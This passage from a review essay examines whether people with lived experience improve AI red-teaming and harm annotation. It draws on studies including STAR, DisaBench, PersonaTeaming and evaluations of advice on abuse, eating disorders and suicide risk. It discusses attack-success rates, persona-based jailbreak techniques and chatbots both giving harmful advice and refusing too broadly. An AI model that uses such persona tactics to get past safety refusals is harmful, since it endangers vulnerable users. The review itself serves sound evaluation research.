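Instructions influence both what testers try and how often they succeed. Weidinger and colleagues took just under 4,000 conversations from each of three exercises (STAR, Anthropic's and DEF CON's) and sorted them by theme. Racism was the main theme of 645 of the STAR conversations, 75 of Anthropic's and 80 of DEF CON's. Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose instructions were fairly open-ended, tended towards crime and other malicious uses, and DEF CON's volunteers towards passwords and personal data. The exercises used different people and models, so instructions cannot explain all of the difference. Still, open-ended instructions did not lead testers to try everything. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that none of Anthropic's crowdworkers had tried to make the model write malicious code, although it had learned some programming.

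Michael Feffer, who led the earlier comparison of six red-teaming exercises, has since tried to isolate the effect of instructions by replacing human testers with software. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used instructions that five organisations had written for people, including those from the Korean study. A language model rewrote each set to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same AI attacker then followed every version against five target models, producing 20,812 usable results.

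Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Naming a harm more precisely had mixed effects. One of the models strongly refused very specific requests about physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. There were only five original texts, so something else about them could explain the apparent effect of examples or definitions. People may also respond to instructions differently than software does.

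Even so, the difference associated with examples, about seven points, is slightly larger than the six-point gap between STAR's in-group and out-group attackers. A comparison that gave survivors one briefing and generic red teamers another could easily measure the effect of the briefing rather than that of lived experience. Giving both groups the same instructions would solve that problem, but the effect of lived experience may depend on what the instructions say. If they already name the group, the rule and the setting, an outsider has less to discover. Researchers might then find an advantage with an open brief and none with a detailed script, and both results could be correct.

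### Ordinary users as auditors

In user-driven auditing, ordinary users choose for themselves where to look for harmful behaviour in systems such as search engines and social media sites. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examined 15 cases in which users had detected or investigated such behaviour while using a platform. These were recent, prominent cases, so they show that users can find serious problems, but not how often users look and find nothing.

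In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for bias in Google Images while thinking aloud, and then to keep a two-week diary of possible harms they met online. Twenty-two people submitted 160 reports, 74 about things they came across in everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. In 77 reports, the participant described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm.

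Participants sometimes noticed problems the researchers had not anticipated. For instance, the researchers had chosen weddings as a search task because the pictures showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, but many participants also remarked on the lack of disabled people.

Eleven participants drew on their own identity for ideas, including one who described herself as plus-size and noticed that pictures of groups left out larger bodies. Eleven drew on their relationships with other people, and twelve on news, films and other media. One participant investigated pictures of gamers after talking with a partner about how few women were in the gaming community. Another searched for maids because of the film *The Help*, which shows black women in domestic service. DeVos and colleagues counted how many people mentioned each kind of influence, not how many valid reports it produced, so the counts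 don't show which was most useful. But the examples weaken the claim that only people who have suffered a harm would think to look for it.

Experts did not attempt the same tasks, so the study cannot show that users outperform them. It also tested a different skill from chatbot red teaming. An image search engine returns pictures straight away, whereas a chatbot may refuse, and the tester then has to get around the refusal.

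In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue that expert audits can test only the hypotheses that experts think of. They built a system to help non-technical users run large audits, and a group of laypeople used it to examine Perspective API, a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the laypeople found the problems that experts had already reported, as well as biases that nobody had flagged. Since these were laypeople in general, the finding supports recruiting a wider range of testers more than it supports recruiting survivors in particular.

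### Simulated personas as a substitute

If lived experience mainly supplies ideas for scenarios, a developer might hope to get them more cheaply from a language model that imagines different users. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *PersonaTeaming*. They used RainbowPlus, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to find versions that provoke harmful replies, and had it write some prompts in character. The characters were experts with an agenda, such as a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor.

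Across six target models, RainbowPlus succeeded in 15.3% of attempts without a persona. The success rate rose to 25.7% with the historical revisionist, but fell to 14.3% with the mother and 13.3% with the yoga instructor. The researchers also let the software invent new personas to suit each prompt. The success rate was 22.3% with invented experts and 16.0% with invented ordinary users, though the ordinary users' prompts were the most varied of all. Deng and colleagues infer from this pattern that a persona's motives and skills raise the success rate, while details of everyday life add variety.

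If human testers work in a similar way, people with lived experience might widen the range of attacks without succeeding more often, and a comparison like STAR's would not detect their contribution. However, results from software are weak evidence about people. The measure of variety is also crude. It is based on how few words the prompts share, so two differently worded prompts can score as varied even if they expose the same failure.

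The experiment does not establish whether personas can replace people. None of the four fixed characters had suffered a harm covered by the test, and no human testers attacked the same models for comparison. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and judged the replies. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas fall far short of real lived experience and can be stereotypical. For high-stakes subjects, they recommend that someone from the relevant community review each persona or, ideally, help write it.

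Eleven industry practitioners also tried the method, writing their own personas and editing the resulting prompts. All of them found that the software suggested directions they would not have thought of. One said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it, but still considered them a useful starting point. Two saw the tool as a cheap alternative when no human testers were available. Participants who edited the generated prompts more tended to succeed more often. This is only weak evidence that human work still matters, because there were just 11 participants and all of them used the persona tool last, after practising with other methods.

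Closeness to a harm could even be a disadvantage. In these sessions, practitioners who wrote personas in the first person were more reluctant to push the model towards harmful content than those who invented somebody else. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they kept pulling back. A survivor trying to make a chatbot insult people like her might hold back for similar reasons. A participant in the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, where distress rose during the task, reported hesitating because the prompts went against their own values.

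Survivors could perhaps attack the AI system through an invented character, using what they know without speaking as themselves. Deng and colleagues think this kind of distance could help protect testers, but warn that it may also make their prompts less like real users' prompts.

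## Whether they recognise harmful outputs that others pass over

The evidence that lived experience helps people recognise harmful replies is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helps people provoke them. In two studies, people from the affected group flagged harmful text more often than outsiders did, or rated it as worse. The differences were modest, and neither study had an independent standard for deciding who was right.

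### In-group and out-group annotators

STAR usually has conversations that attack a demographic group rated by members of that group, but Weidinger and colleagues also had people from other groups read some of them for comparison. In-group annotators judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators (p < 0.01). The two groups of annotators barely differed on stereotypes, at 44% and 41% (p = 0.37).

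The paper gives inconsistent figures for the combined result. The text gives the share of conversations flagged as 45% for in-group annotators and 30% for out-group annotators, but the tables put the out-group figure at 39% in one place and 38% in another. The tables must be closer to the truth, because out-group annotators flagged about 41% of each kind of conversation, so their combined rate cannot be near 30%. Strictly, it cannot be 39% either, so the gap between the two groups may be nearer four points than six.

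The researchers also read a sample of the annotators' written reasons. In-group annotators more often objected when a reply alluded to their group without naming it, or praised it with a "positive" stereotype. Out-group annotators more often gave the chatbot credit for a refusal or a disclaimer. But they were more likely to flag replies in which the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark go unchallenged, even if it had not endorsed the remark. A developer that replaced all its out-group annotators might therefore lose some findings while gaining others.

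The nine-point gap on hate speech is hard to interpret, partly because in-group and out-group annotators mostly read different conversations, with only 17% read by at least one of each. The instructions may also have influenced the annotators. One example states that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it, "due to their lived experience", and lists the groups for which the annotator is best suited to judge. Someone who has just read that may feel expected to judge strictly, and in-group annotators did choose "definitely broke the rule" more often.

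### A benchmark built with disabled people

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that gave affected people much more control. Over 100 disabled people, recruited through a network of disabled employees, joined five one-hour online workshops and discussed how AI systems had failed them. They also described tactics that reliably brought out harmful replies, such as writing as an employer or dismissing a condition like chronic fatigue as exaggerated.

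Red teamers and disabled contributors then turned these failures into a harm taxonomy with twelve categories. The categories include dangerous physical advice, pity, stereotyping and "digital strain", text so long or badly organised that it overloads some readers. Each category had to describe something models actually did, and disabled contributors could veto any they did not recognise as a harm.

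The team wrote 175 prompts, 94 of them adversarial and 81 benign. One adversarial prompt asked why people with visual impairments should not vote, while a benign one asked how a blind person can cook an egg. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered every prompt, producing 525 responses. The team had four annotators, who between them had experience of limited mobility, neurodivergence, mental health conditions and low vision. Two of the four labelled each response harmful or safe, without knowing which model had written it. When they disagreed, an adjudicator with red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability decided.

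The annotators agreed on 382 responses and labelled 17.5% of those harmful. The adjudicator labelled 57 of the other 143 harmful, bringing the overall rate to 23.6%. Of the responses to benign prompts, 13.9% were harmful. In one, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked what could go wrong, and the model gave a thorough list. Such a list could worsen the anxiety of someone with agoraphobia.

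The team wrote its prompts to expose failures it already knew about, and some of the "benign" ones are loaded, such as "Do amputations leave people less than whole?" The 13.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often disabled users receive harmful replies.

The researchers also ran two automated classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate speech detector, on the same responses. The classifiers flagged 1% and 2% of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful, or between one and three responses each.

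### What DisaBench can show about lived experience

Kim, Tanase and Mallon conclude that people with lived experience catch what standard evaluation misses. Their annotators did catch problems that the classifiers missed, but we can't tell whether this was because they were disabled, since the study had no control group of non-disabled people labelling the same responses. Most people, disabled or not, would see the danger in telling a blind person to touch a hot pan. The failures were also less subtle than the conclusion suggests. Stereotyping made up 42% of the harmful responses on which annotators agreed, and it was one of the categories they agreed on most easily.

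The nearest thing to a control is the adjudicator, who, according to the paper, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. The adjudicator called 40% of the disputed responses harmful, while 50% of the annotators' votes on those responses were "harmful". But every dispute consisted of one "harmful" vote and one "safe" vote, so the annotators' figure would have been 50% however strict or lenient they were. Across all 525 responses, about 26% of their votes were "harmful". Another disabled annotator, shown only the disputed cases, might also have called 40% of them harmful. Whichever way the adjudicator ruled, someone with lived experience had already reached the same verdict.

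The adjudicator never saw the 382 responses on which the annotators agreed. Those include the clearest failures, so a non-disabled reader's mistakes on them would have been the most informative.

Microsoft could make a better comparison between annotators with different disabilities, using labels it already holds. Having one disability does not give a person lived experience of another, and the team acknowledges that it had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing. If annotators flagged harms related to their own disability in replies that colleagues with other disabilities had labelled safe, that would support the paper's claim. Annotators did give the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience, but they were rating prompts. Their labels for the models' replies would be more useful evidence.

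The classifiers were a weak baseline. They detect slurs, threats and other open abuse, so their failure to flag a bad cooking instruction shows only that they are unsuited to this task. A fairer baseline would be a current language model that is given the taxonomy and used to judge each reply against it.

### Disabled people, non-disabled people and AI

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) included a control group of non-disabled people, which DisaBench lacks. They studied social media comments, not chatbot replies. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate comments for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist, and the other 25 were unrelated to disability or described disabled people's own experiences. Four language models rated the same comments. The table gives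 the average ratings for the two kinds of comment and the difference between them, which roughly measures how well each rater told them apart.

| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
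| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled people did, but the two groups gave the other comments almost identical scores. If disabled people were just quicker to take offence, they would probably have rated everything higher. This pattern is therefore better evidence of recognition than STAR's higher rate of flagging. Still, non-disabled people gave the ableist comments an average of 6.19, so they generally saw the prejudice but thought it milder. They may have missed particular comments altogether, which an average would not show.

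GPT-4's ratings of the two kinds of comment were slightly further apart than disabled people's ratings. Claude was more prone to false alarms. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, and Claude rated it 6.6, compared with 1.33 from disabled people. A developer that relied on such ratings might end up suppressing disability advocacy.

The three toxicity filters that Phutane and colleagues tested gave ableist comments average toxicity scores of 3.3 to 4.0, while disabled people gave them 7.07. When the language models rated ableism, only Gemini scored the ableist comments lower than disabled people did. Kim, Tanase and Mallon cite this study as showing that AI systems systematically underestimate disability harm, but its results support that claim only for the filters and Gemini.

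Disabled people had a clearer advantage in explaining what was wrong. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have light-sensitive migraines. Claude replied that the comment misunderstood disability, an explanation that could apply to almost any condition. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some vision. Other annotators could learn that fact from a briefing.

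In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories about characters who shared their disability, explain the problem and rewrite the sentences. GPT-4o did the same task. Another 106 disabled people, who were told that both sets of annotations came from AI, then assessed them. They agreed with the two sets about equally often, 72% of the time on average. When asked to choose, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

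GPT-4o seems to have won largely because of its presentation. Participants praised its clarity and consistency, whereas the researchers had produced the human set by editing GPT-4o's summaries of many people's answers. On identifying ableist phrases, the task closest to red-team annotation, the human set scored slightly higher in six of the seven disability groups, though the overall difference was not significant. More importantly, participants assessed what each set had flagged, and the researchers did not measure how much ableism either set had missed.

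Language models seem to judge some kinds of harm better than others. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model flagged 92% of the texts that people had labelled as hate speech, and 82% of the texts it flagged had that label. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models and trained annotators agreed closely about how image descriptions treated disability. That task was narrower, since the model mainly had to compare two texts and verify the differences.

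Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that models judged overt harm, such as violence, fairly reliably but were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different models also often disagreed about the same output. Several of DisaBench's categories concern advice, so a model that does well on hate speech might still miss harmful advice.

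Models can also miss the context of a remark. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on sentences about autism. The models often flagged words that autistic people use for themselves, such as "aspie", yet passed sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness. Examples labelled by people did little to correct this. Larger models may do better, but nobody seems to have tested a current one against DisaBench's annotators. Microsoft plans to release the prompts and responses but withhold the labels to protect the annotators' privacy, so outsiders will have to recruit their own annotators to make the comparison.

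### Circularity

A study is circular when the same group both defines a harm and detects it. If disabled annotators' judgments determine which replies count as harmful, those annotators cannot miss a harm, and an outsider who disagrees with them is wrong by definition.

DisaBench comes close to this. Disabled contributors could veto categories, disabled specialists helped write the prompts, and all three authors were annotators. The other studies have milder versions of the problem. Phutane and colleagues collected most of their ableist comments by searching for posts where disabled people complained about ableism, so it isn't surprising that other disabled people rated them higher than non-disabled people did. A remark that non-disabled people would have noticed, but that no disabled person had complained about, was unlikely to enter the dataset. Smith and colleagues used only stories that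 at least two of three disabled pilot readers considered ableist.

For some harms, using the group's reaction as the standard is partly justified. If hardly any disabled people mind a phrase, it is hard to argue that it insults them, though one member can still misjudge what the others think. Other harms do not depend on how people react. Bad advice about handling a hot pan can burn people whatever they think of the advice, and a reply that talks a disabled person out of applying for a suitable job does damage even if the person is grateful. DisaBench has a category for lost opportunities of this kind. But if its contributors had grown used to being steered into a narrow range of jobs, they might not have recognised the harm, and their veto would have removed it from the test.

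*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) compared how 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated the ableism of comments. On a scale from 0 to 10, the American participants gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average of 5.28, and the Indian participants gave it 1.63. Many Indian participants also considered it good health advice to tell someone that losing weight would relieve their pain.

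The researchers treat the Indian ratings as the "ground truth" when assessing language models, and they find that the American-built models exaggerated ableism by this standard. Yet they also write that Indian participants overlooked the infantilising tone of some comments. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if disabled people in India set the standard for India, they can't have overlooked ableism there. If they can overlook it, their ratings are not the ground truth, and the researchers need some other reason for thinking that the Americans saw more clearly.

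### Disagreement within the group

Greater tolerance among Indians does not fully explain the difference between the two countries. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" received 8.13 for ableism in India and 0.67 in the United States, where participants considered it rude but not specific to disability. Only three to five people rated each comment, so the averages for individual comments are uncertain. People with the same disability in the study also disagreed, which matters to a developer that can afford only a few annotators.

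Researchers often measure agreement with kappa (κ), on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

DisaBench's annotators agreed about 382 of 525 responses, or 73%. But they called most responses safe, so two of them could often agree without having noticed the same things. About 26.4% of their votes were for "harmful". If they had voted at random at that rate, both would have said "harmful" 7% of the time and "safe" 54% of the time, so they would have agreed 61% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.73 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.3, in line with the average of 0.31 that the paper reports.

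For pity, κ was only 0.09, although annotators probably agreed about at least two-thirds of the responses, because disputes were most common in two other categories, where they affected a third of responses. The figure is also imprecise, because it comes from only 33 responses (11 prompts put to three models). If about a fifth of the votes on these were for "harmful", a rough 95% confidence interval for κ would run from −0.4 to 0.6. DisaBench therefore cannot establish that pity is more contentious than other harms.

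Even so, Kim, Tanase and Mallon are probably right that some of the disagreement is genuine and not the result of vague guidelines, since the same guidelines produced much closer agreement about physical harm. Some disabled people find admiration patronising, while others enjoy it. One of the Indian participants said life was harder for disabled people and it was sometimes nice to be commended for staying positive. In Smith and colleagues' first exercise, κ within the seven disability groups ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, even though every participant had a degree and some training or coursework in disability or diversity.

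Larger studies of the general public show that group membership explains only part of such disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) analyses a chatbot safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. Demographic characteristics predicted the ratings only weakly, though they were better predictors in a dataset of toxic comments.

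Annotators' beliefs also affect what they recognise as harmful. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-black language as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found that only half agreed that comments were toxic when a widely used filter rated them 90% likely to be. Two disabled annotators with different politics might disagree with each other more than either does with a sympathetic annotator who isn't disabled.

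In one of Smith and colleagues' stories, Emily, who is blind, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants called the sentence ableist, some because it praised her for something so ordinary. A developer that showed it to one such reader would have a one-in-three chance of hearing an objection. The developer would need eight readers for at least a 95% chance of hearing one or more objections, assuming that they judged independently (1 − (2/3)⁸ = 0.96).

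The developer would then have to decide how to handle a sentence that most of the affected group finds harmless. A majority vote would discard the objection. DisaBench instead left each dispute to its adjudicator, which is odd for a benchmark based on the belief that people without lived experience miss subtle harms. The adjudicator's decisions account for 57 of the roughly 124 responses finally labelled harmful.

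### Independent checks

For some harms, researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring consequences. Instructors who teach blind people to cook could try a model's advice in a kitchen. To test for digital strain, researchers could give dyslexic readers a long reply and a shorter version with the same content, then measure how quickly and how well they understood each. DisaBench also has a category for worse service after a user discloses a disability. To test for this, researchers could ask a model the same question with and without the disclosure, remove any mention of disability from the answers, and have people rate their quality without knowing which is which.

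Pity and stereotyping have no such obvious outcome to measure, but researchers can at least keep annotators from setting the standard they are judged by. One panel of disabled people could write the taxonomy, and a larger panel, recruited separately, could read the replies and report its reactions. New annotators, some disabled and some not, would then predict what share of the larger panel had objected to each reply. Disabled people would still set the standard, but no annotator would be right by definition. Outsiders who had read disabled people's explanations could take the same test, as could a language model. The test would also make use of disagreement within the panel. If a third of the panel objected to Emily's coffee, an annotator who predicted that share would score better than one who predicted that everyone or no one would object.

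If researchers explain a flagged harm to people who missed it, to see whether they change their minds, that test needs its own control. One autistic participant in Smith and colleagues' study saw no ableism in a story at first, then accepted some of the objections after reading the annotations. The participant may have come to notice a real harm or been persuaded to see one that wasn't there. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could include equally fluent objections to harmless sentences and count how many people accept those objections.

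## Where survivors and professional experts notice different things

A developer that wants testers who understand a harm can recruit people who have suffered it as well as professional experts, such as therapists or the technicians who check abuse victims' phones for spyware. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot advice to both groups. The experts found most of it defective, while most of the survivors felt able to follow it. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups answered different questions.

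### Advice about abusive partners

Technology-facilitated abuse means using phones, shared accounts, trackers or cameras to watch, harass or control someone, in this case an intimate partner. The researchers gathered 193 questions about it from academic papers, Reddit and Quora. One survivor asked whether an app can still reach your data after you uninstall it. Of the 193 questions, 139 seemed to come from people seeking protection, and the rest could have come from abusers. The researchers assessed GPT-4o's answers to all 139, and answers to 43 of them from each of three other chatbots (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, which specialise in partner violence), for a total of 268 replies.

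Two researchers divided the replies between them, compared them with published guidance and rated their accuracy, completeness and safety. None of the paper's authors had experienced partner violence, though two had trained as advocates and worked with survivors. The raters judged 81% of replies ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% lacked important safety warnings. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 86% of replies were imperfect, apparently because that figure includes replies whose only fault was being unsafe.

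The 114 survivors, recruited online, each read five of 180 question-and-answer pairs. They rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult that would be. The share who felt at least somewhat confident ranged from 72% for Ruth to over 87% for Claude and Aimee. Aimee had the highest average confidence score, although only Ruth's score differed significantly from the others. Yet the experts rated Aimee's replies unsafe more often than any other chatbot's (74%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o).

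Prakash and colleagues also checked whether survivors felt more confident in the replies that experts had judged perfect, and found no significant difference. The test was weak because only 22 replies were perfect, including ten from GPT-4o and two from Aimee, and the analysis split perfect and imperfect replies by chatbot, which made eight groups and 28 comparisons. With about three ratings per reply, Aimee's perfect replies had around six ratings in total. Pooling the chatbots would have given about 70 ratings of perfect replies and 500 of the rest. If the ratings were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points on the four-point scale, slightly less than the gap between Aimee and Ruth. The published analysis could easily have missed a difference of that size.

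Even a large study might find no difference, because nobody asked the survivors whether the advice was right. A survivor can be certain that she could change her passwords while an expert is equally certain that new passwords won't stop an ex-partner from posting about her, and both are correct. The researchers separated the questions deliberately because they believed only survivors could say whether advice was actionable. The study therefore cannot show how well experts would have predicted the survivors' difficulties, or how many errors the survivors would have caught if asked. They would probably have caught some, since they expressed doubt about a proposed solution 54 times in their comments. But their general confidence is not reassuring, because confident readers are more likely to act on advice, including bad advice.

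The comments also describe what can stop a person from using technically sound advice. Survivors mentioned technical difficulty 92 times and money 43 times. They called replies overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, which began every answer with a standard preamble and answered one question in 692 words.

Survivors raised fear of retaliation 72 times. When GPT-4o suggested getting a separate phone plan, one participant pointed out that their spouse paid the bills and that the change could start an argument about why they wanted it. The experts shared this general worry, noting 80 times that a reply should have warned that changes might provoke the abuser. Survivors added details about how a particular piece of advice could do so, which a red teamer could turn into a new scenario.

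The experts noticed missing technical advice that survivors could not be expected to know just from having been spied on. A factory reset removes most spyware, but a program can survive one if somebody has disabled the phone's built-in restrictions and installed it alongside the operating system. The experts noted 49 times that a reply should have mentioned this. They noted 47 times that a reply had left out a simple check, which is to open a banking app. Many of these apps will not run on a phone altered in this way.

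Experience may even mislead a survivor. The experts found ten cases in which chatbots listed static on calls, odd texts or pop-ups as signs of spyware, and a survivor who had heard static while her partner was spying on her might well agree. The researchers do not consider these signs reliable, based on their work in clinics. Clinics instead look for signs that an abuser knows too much about what the survivor does on her phone. The survivor is best placed to notice this, but she may need a technician to explain what it means.

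The models in the study are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and the researchers did not use Claude's extended reasoning. Each chatbot also had to answer without first asking who paid for the phone or whether the couple still lived together. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence about chatbots at the end of 2026. However, the distinction between correct advice and usable advice does not depend on the model, and newer models might produce enough perfect replies for a better comparison.

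### Eating disorders

People who report abuse by a partner usually regard it as harmful, but people with an eating disorder may not see their own behaviour that way. Wang, Chu and colleagues explain in *Safer for Whom?* (2026) that people can experience food restriction or compulsive exercise as part of who they are, or as progress towards a goal, and so ask a chatbot to help them do more of it. If a developer had such a person rate a plan for rapid weight loss, a high score could mean the plan was dangerous.

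One reason to prefer former patients as judges is that they may remember both why the advice appealed to them and what it did to them, as Sharon Maxwell did when she tested Tessa. Their memories are less useful for learning the slang and diets that people who are currently ill use.

Wang and colleagues, who include one of Tessa's designers, got that current knowledge from 97 questions posted on an online forum. They describe it in one place as a support forum and in another as a pro-anorexia community. The people who wrote the questions probably had lived experience, but they did not take part in the study. In one post, given in paraphrase, the writer said they were close to their "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) and asked how to lose 20 pounds in a month. An outsider might have asked about the 20 pounds but would probably not have used the abbreviation, which is one of the few clues that the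 writer is ill.

Three recent open-weight models answered each question without a user profile, then again with short invented profiles. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a profile. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100, so the models had often missed a vulnerability that the wording only implied. Profiles with a low body mass index also raised safety scores, by about 15 points for two models and 25 for the third. Researchers already knew of the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, so a team could design this comparison without recruiting former patients.

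The judging relied on clinical knowledge. Clinicians had helped to develop the harm taxonomy, Claude graded the replies against it, and one annotator with clinical expertise checked a sample. Claude and the annotator agreed on 74% of 628 grades, and where they differed, Claude usually rated the risk lower. The rubric required graders to consider signs of vulnerability in the question, but the annotator read the replies without the posts that had prompted them. A tip about skipping breakfast could be harmless or dangerous depending on the post it answered.

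*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) used constructed prompts instead of real posts, because a post mixes disclosure, emotion and request, and the researchers wanted to vary these separately. They combined statements such as "I have anorexia" with requests such as "Can I eat butter?" to make 11,712 prompts. A clinician among the paper's authors rated 268 replies and judged only 44.7% safe. Even when nothing in the prompt suggested illness, she judged about 30% of the advice from two of the three models unsafe, though that figure is based on at most 23 replies per model. The models were small and already dated, so the rates don't describe current chatbots.

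The clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study rated every outright refusal safe, although clinicians also advised the team that refusal alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues argue that refusing all questions about food can treat ordinary concerns as illness and withhold useful guidance. Former patients could say what they would have done after a refusal. Some might have given up, and others might have gone to a forum with worse advice. Neither paper reports asking former patients about this, or having anyone with lived experience of an eating disorder judge the replies.

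### Teenagers and people at risk of suicide

Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped to develop 22 safety criteria for *SAFE-Teen*, an evaluation of chatbots that talk to teenagers (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A language model then played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria by default, and 24.9% when they were given the user's age and instructed to focus on safety.

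The clinicians' experience helped in planning how the conversations might go. In different versions of a scenario, the simulated teenager disclosed less, turned down help or argued with a refusal. Arguing raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 points in the default condition, an effect that a test with one message and one reply would have missed.

Clinicians also judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded real, but actual teenagers might have been better at that. A clinician mostly hears how teenagers talk to clinicians. As Mock and colleagues note, teenagers often fear that a clinician will tell their parents, so they may write differently to a chatbot. The paper does draw on earlier research in which teenagers named emotional dependency, harmful health advice and flattery as risks, so their views had some indirect influence on the test.

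A similar problem arises in VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, which also uses a language model to play the user. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the user's risk at the level the designers intended in 71.6% of 208 cases. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than intended. Either the simulated users understated their danger or the clinicians missed it. People who have been suicidal could help distinguish these explanations by reading the messages and saying how they would have expressed such thoughts.

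Researchers also need to know how often clinicians disagree with each other before treating a disagreement between survivors and clinicians as a difference in expertise. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which two clinicians rating the same conversation agreed 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it responded appropriately. If a survivor matched a clinician 40% of the time on the second question, they would agree with that clinician slightly more often than another clinician would.

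Some studies include people with lived experience, but in ways that make it impossible to compare them with professional experts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, had psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems write the categories and scoring guide for a test of crisis responses. This group noticed that the initial list did not cover risky behaviour such as dangerous driving, which people sometimes use to punish themselves, much as others use self-harm. Four annotators from the same mix of backgrounds then sorted 206 messages into the categories, with moderate agreement (kappa = 0.55). The researchers pooled the annotators' results, so the figure cannot be used to tell whether lived experience accounted for any of the disagreement.

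In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) gave people with lived experience a larger role as judges. They surveyed people about past suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, turned each account into a short case description, and had GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet respond to it. In a follow-up, 111 participants rated the response to their own case. About 86% agreed with the model's recommended actions, and around 70% thought the response would have made them feel understood. However, they rated the accuracy of the case descriptions at only 3.16 out of 5, so many participants were judging advice about a story that did not quite match their own.

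The researchers also used participants' own ratings of their past danger as the standard for the models' risk assessments, arguing that clinicians' predictions are only modestly accurate. This standard is still uncomfortable in one of their published cases, in which a 22-year-old woman's partner isolates her, hits her, takes her earnings and coerces her into sex. She lives in constant fear but does not believe her life is in immediate danger. She knows her partner better than any clinician does, but a specialist who had followed many such relationships might be more worried than she is. If a model rated the danger as highly as that specialist would, the benchmark could mark it wrong.

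To compare survivors and clinicians fairly, researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions about the same replies, including questions that each group is expected to answer poorly. None of these studies did that. A researcher could start with Vowels and colleagues' cases and have clinicians rate the replies that participants have already rated. The clinicians would also predict what the participants said, which would show whether clinicians can learn to anticipate survivors' reactions by treating them.

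### Faith leaders as stand-ins

Organisers sometimes recruit people who speak for a community. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) held a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research in which 11 Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders from the Seattle area tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The leaders tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios.

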